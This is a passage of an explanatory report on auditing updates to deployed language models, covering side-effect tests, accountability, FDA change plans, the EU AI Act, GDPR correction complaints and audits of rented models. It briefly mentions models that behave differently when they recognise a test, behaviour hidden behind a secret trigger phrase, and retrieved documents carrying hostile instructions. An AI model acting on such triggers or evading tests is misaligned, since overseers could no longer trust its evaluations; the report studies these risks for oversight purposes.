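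The researchers suspect overfitting. Every training example shares one subject, so the model learns to represent that subject slightly whatever text it is given. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces. A method that succeeds on narrowly trained test models may therefore be detecting a flaw in how researchers make them, and could fail on a developer's broader update. The Velmora operator would probably mix in ordinary text anyway, as Slocum and colleagues did.

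Kocher and colleagues responded to this objection by diluting the training data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method still found more relevant words than the activation method at every level of dilution. That is a good reply to the point about dilution, but the underlying update still had a single subject. The model with 52 biases is more like a real one, and on that model the method left up to two-thirds of the biases unmatched.

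Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes, and measured how each had changed in its willingness to comply with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. On models and categories that the adapters hadn't seen, the best design was right 56% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 52% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 48% and 51% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. Detecting accidental side effects is much harder than detecting a planted topic.

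It is hard to establish that a feature found in a fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings. Even a correct reading of a feature may therefore not show whether the update caused it.

### When tests and internal readings disagree

Kaplan compared the two approaches on the same models. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and asked the models questions such as whether they would accept being switched off or seek resources they didn't need. To find out how much the scores varied by chance, he first compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference.

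Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. But its internal readings changed steadily as the harmful share grew, and when Kaplan turned reasoning off, its answers changed too. Behavioural tests in the usual setting, with reasoning on, had missed a real change that would have appeared in the answers if an operator had later reduced reasoning to save money.

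But anyone who relied on the internal readings alone would also have been misled, because the readings didn't show that users with reasoning switched on would see almost no difference. A reading can show that something inside the model has changed without showing which answers, if any, will change.

Tests can also miss behaviour that depends on a secret phrase, as in Goel and colleagues' first experiment, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan found no sign that such recognition had affected his results but couldn't rule it out. He used only two small models, and the training was deliberately harmful, so an ordinary factual update like the Osei correction may well cause a much smaller shift. The Velmora operator should still test the assistant at every reasoning setting that investors will use, and repeat the tests if a setting changes, even if the weights stay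 the same.

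## Whether opaque weight changes weaken accountability and safety review

Tests for side effects can put an upper limit on how much an update changed, at least for short decisions, but they can't rule out changes nobody thought to look for. This gap is the basis for one argument that changing a deployed model's weights weakens accountability for it.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which people are accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. The argument that opaque updates weaken accountability has four steps.

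1. To give such an account, the operator must be able to say what it changed, why, and with what effect.
2. For a weight change, the record of the update establishes what the operator did and why, but not how the model's answers changed.
3. A safety review tests only a sample of the model's behaviour, so it can't completely fill that gap.
4. A finding about the old model therefore doesn't carry over to the new one until somebody checks it again, so every weight update reopens the review.

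Suppose a reviewer finds in February that the Velmora assistant never recommends particular shares, and in March the operator edits Osei's name into the weights. The change record doesn't show whether the edit affected share recommendations. After forty more edits, the deployed model is 41 versions newer than the one the reviewer examined.

### Weights can be logged perfectly

One objection to the second step is that engineers can record weight changes well. A hash identifies the exact checkpoint, a saved delta records how much each weight changed, and an archive preserves each version. A reviewer can also load an earlier version of the model and question it, which is impossible with an earlier version of a human official.

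The archive is good evidence that weight changes can be traced, but it doesn't settle what effect they have. As Usama and Qadir's news-sorting update showed, a reviewer can read all the training text and still miss a side effect, and comparing checkpoints helps only with the questions somebody thinks to ask. The archive's value for accountability therefore also depends on whether anyone outside the company can use it.

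### Nobody reads a large document store either

A second objection is that the argument compares weights with an idealised document store. A real store may hold 21 million Wikipedia passages, too many for a reviewer to read. A new document can also contain hostile instructions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, plain retrieval made the model much worse at answering older questions, even though its weights did not change.

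A document store lets the operator identify many answers that a new document could not have changed, even though the document's effects are hard to predict. If the weights, settings and rest of the prompt are the same, and the search returns the same passages as before, the new document can't have changed the answer, apart from numerical noise. The operator can rerun just the search on a month of logged questions and see where the document appears. If it appears for 140 questions out of 100,000, the operator has only those 140 answers to compare, whereas a weight edit could have changed all 100,000.

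This advantage depends on good logs and on a store that, unlike ERASE's, doesn't rewrite its other entries. An operator who keeps no record of what the search returned is not much better off than one who edits weights.

### Reviewers judge behaviour, whatever the mechanism

A reviewer might also object that the mechanism is irrelevant because a safety review should judge what the assistant does. Examiners license drivers without inspecting their brains, and regulators have approved drugs before anyone understood how they worked.

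When tests are the only evidence of how a model behaves, the case for retesting after a weight change is stronger, because the results apply only to the version tested. Understanding a mechanism can justify skipping a test. Nobody rechecks a calculator's arithmetic after repainting its case, because the paint doesn't touch the circuits. Engineers can't yet tell with that much confidence which parts of a language model a weight change affects.

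Reviewers shouldn't exempt a change from safety review merely because it was made in a document store. If a new document alters safety-related answers, those answers need testing too.

### How much of the review an update reopens

The weakest step in the argument is from saying that somebody should check again to saying that the review must start again, because much of the checking can be automatic. For example, Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying recorded faults, and an updated model passes if the checking program still approves its proposals, even if their wording has changed. For short decisions, a leakage certificate can also put a limit on how far out of date an earlier finding is.

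Small changes can still accumulate. Usama and Qadir certify a limit on the share of decisions that each update can change outside its declared scope, and these limits add up over successive updates. After 41 updates with a limit of 5% each, the combined limit is above 100%, which is too high to rule anything out. The operator can avoid this by also comparing the latest model directly with the one the reviewer examined.

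The argument is therefore defensible only in a narrower form. After a weight update, the operator must repeat checks well beyond the update's subject, and the reviewer needs to see the results, but accountability is still possible. Existing rules differ greatly in how much of this checking they require.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that expects to retrain its AI software would therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them along with the device. The maker can then make those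 changes without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and the FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

- a description of a limited number of specific changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks fixed in advance
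- an assessment of the risks and benefits of each change, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect

The guidance itself is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally puts the device in breach of the law.

The plan directly addresses the main worry about weight changes. Tests have to cover the functions an update is meant to improve and any others it might affect. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against small declines adding up. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data, and the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about test data they use repeatedly. If an update fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it has to record the failure and withhold the update.

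In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. An update that passes the agreed tests needs no new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker has to apply again before claiming this ability, because the plan has no method for testing it. A new application is also required in another example, where a maker retrains ventilator software for a planned purpose but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the plan. The authorisation therefore covers the method of testing as well as the change.

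Users should be able to learn what changed. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the label may have to summarise each change and the evidence for it, and explain how the maker will inform users, for example through a version history. The 2024 guidance also suggests that makers consider whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, and whether they will rerun old patient data through the updated model and tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. The Velmora operator's equivalent would be to contact the investors who were told that Osei was chief executive.

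Usama and Qadir argue that rules like these presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where its developer said it would, and they know of no earlier method that supplies such evidence for language models. Their account of the rules somewhat overstates what the FDA asks for, which is reasonable assurance from tests chosen for the device. A few measures, such as the rates of missed emergencies and false alarms, cover most of what an alarm does, but no comparably short list covers a model that writes free text.

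The FDA is still working out how to regulate such models. In August, it asked for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Regulators elsewhere are also interested in change plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* covers an international forum's work on common principles for these plans.

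### Logs and declared changes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that tells investors who runs a company would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale. Providers and the organisations using the system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specifically require a hash of the weights or a list of the passages used to produce each answer.

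It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must record which reference database the system searched. An operator who logs the version of a document store with every answer keeps a similar record.

Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The documentation has to explain how the provider will keep the system compliant, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test for effects outside the declared change. It therefore leaves more to the provider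 and to technical standards than the FDA's guidance does.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Thresholds based on computing power

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. A company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a model provider's duties. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

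The computing power needed for full fine-tuning is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, another company would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. Using tens of thousands of documents to train a fact into a model takes thousands of times less computing power than the threshold, and a ROME edit takes even less. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats this as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue.

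Some developers have used similar measures in their safety policies to decide when to assess a model again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, if those changes meant that an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applied.

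Companies revise these policies often, so the numbers are examples and may not be the current limits. The policies mainly addressed dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. More training tends to make a model more capable, so the computing power used in training is a sensible warning sign of such abilities.

The amount of computing power an update uses is a poor guide to whether it changed what a model says. Usama and Qadir's news-sorting update used very little and still changed many answers outside its scope. A review can also lack the right test, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it had to roll back.

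### Correcting a false statement about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used it to challenge false statements that ChatGPT made about individuals.

The privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024, over a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. The company said it could filter answers to prompts that named him, but not without blocking other information about him.

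The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children, but gave his real home town and correct details about his family. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete it and fine-tune the model.

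The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which received it in September 2024. The Irish regulator told the news site TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the case.

Both accounts come from the complainants' side, but they illustrate the difference between correcting an answer and correcting a model. With web search, the model may answer correctly about Holmen as long as the search runs and finds a reliable page. Otherwise, the model answers from its weights again.

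Whether the law requires more than that depends partly on whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that storing a language model isn't storing personal data, though people still have rights over what the system produces. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious later that year, saying regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A reliable filter or search result might be an adequate correction under Hamburg's view, but noyb has a stronger case for demanding a change to the model itself if the weights do contain the data.

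### How long an audit of someone else's model lasts

The cases so far have assumed that the operator controls the model. But a company that rents a model over the internet has to answer for decisions made with it, even though another company decides when the model changes. Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit still describes the model. In New York City, for example, an employer can rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for up to a year.

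To test whether an audit lasts that long, Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in their university and their name, with pronouns to match. Each test of one model on one business idea ran each of 216 founder profiles 25 times. With repeats in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, Facchini logged 248,400 calls to the models.

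Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every test of the original business idea, but the size and form of this preference were less stable. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. The model that replaced it gave them about €9,000 more, but the gap between elite-university founders and others in the share who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the preference had shrunk.

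Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. OpenAI presents this version as a fixed snapshot, but its average preference for elite founders had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and a small advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared. Together, the differences were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single one passed the strictest test. The preference for elite founders was almost the same in a repeat five weeks after the September 2026 test.

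This is moderate evidence that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed. The prompts were identical, but Facchini hadn't recorded which model the provider reported serving in 2025. Other models also varied a good deal over short periods. GPT-5.6's preference moved about as much within one test as over five weeks. Even if GPT-4.1's behaviour did change, a change to its weights may not have been the cause. OpenAI warns in its documentation that changes to its computing infrastructure can alter a model's output.

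The providers' own documents are stronger evidence that audits go out of date. Of the four original models, providers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has scheduled the fourth for shutdown in January 2027. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months' notice for generally available models but gave about three for the ones in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. In October 2026, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced the change in a changelog, and the old name continued to work. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same, though private agreements with large customers may differ.

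Given these findings, control over which version of a model runs matters at least as much as whether its weights can be read. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can't read the weights either, but it can keep the version its auditor tested, whereas a company that rents a model can lose that version on a date the model's provider chooses. Facchini notes that the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it's in use, even if the system relies on another company's model. As Facchini reads it, the Act doesn't set a notice period for changes to that model.

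Facchini proposes starting new audits when events such as a redirect or a retirement notice occur, instead of on a fixed date. Auditors could also test the same property across several generations of models. That worked for the preference for elite universities because all the models shared it, but it wouldn't work for a fact edited into one checkpoint.

### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can detect some changes that a provider doesn't announce. They can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, collect new answers later and test whether the two sets differ by more than repeated answers from an unchanged model normally would.

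Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It typically detected alterations such as compressed weights about 77% of the time, using an average of about ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Testing with the nearly tied prompts that Chauvin and colleagues look for is more sensitive.

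Detecting a change in a model's answers doesn't identify the cause. According to Facchini, Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service in July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. A customer comparing answers might have detected the filter and wrongly concluded that the model had been retrained. Usama and Qadir point out that every useful update also makes the new version differ from the old one, so a difference alone is not a sign that something has gone wrong.

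If a customer's tests find no change, that is only weak evidence that the provider made no narrow edit. A customer who asks 300 general questions will probably never mention Velmora Freight, so they could miss the Osei edit unless it also changed other answers. Facchini therefore recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it. Customers would then know when to rerun their tests, although they would still have to trust the provider's label.

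### What the rules ask of a retrieval store

An operator can't avoid all of these rules by putting a correction in a document store, because only some of them depend on whether a change involved training. The others depend on what the change does.

| Rule | What it depends on | Whether a new document can count |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for devices | Possible effect on safety or effectiveness | Yes |
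| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned effect on compliance, or a new purpose | Yes, because the rule covers the whole system |
| Commission's test for modified general-purpose models | Computing power used in the modification | No, because adding a document involves no training |
| GDPR | Whether the document contains personal data | Yes, and the operator can correct or delete the text |

The FDA's guidance doesn't mention retrieval stores, and most of its examples involve retraining. But if a hospital assistant counts as a medical device and bases its dosing advice on a store of treatment guidelines, replacing one guideline could affect patients as much as retraining the model would. The maker would therefore have to consider whether the change needed a new authorisation.

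A change control plan might cover such updates, but the maker could not list every future document, and the FDA wants the planned changes to be few and specific. The maker could instead describe one type of change, such as replacing a guideline with a newer edition from the same medical society, and set the tests the assistant must pass each time. The FDA suggests limits of this kind for updates that software makes automatically. The plan would then not cover a guideline from a new publisher, or one for patients outside the device's authorised use.
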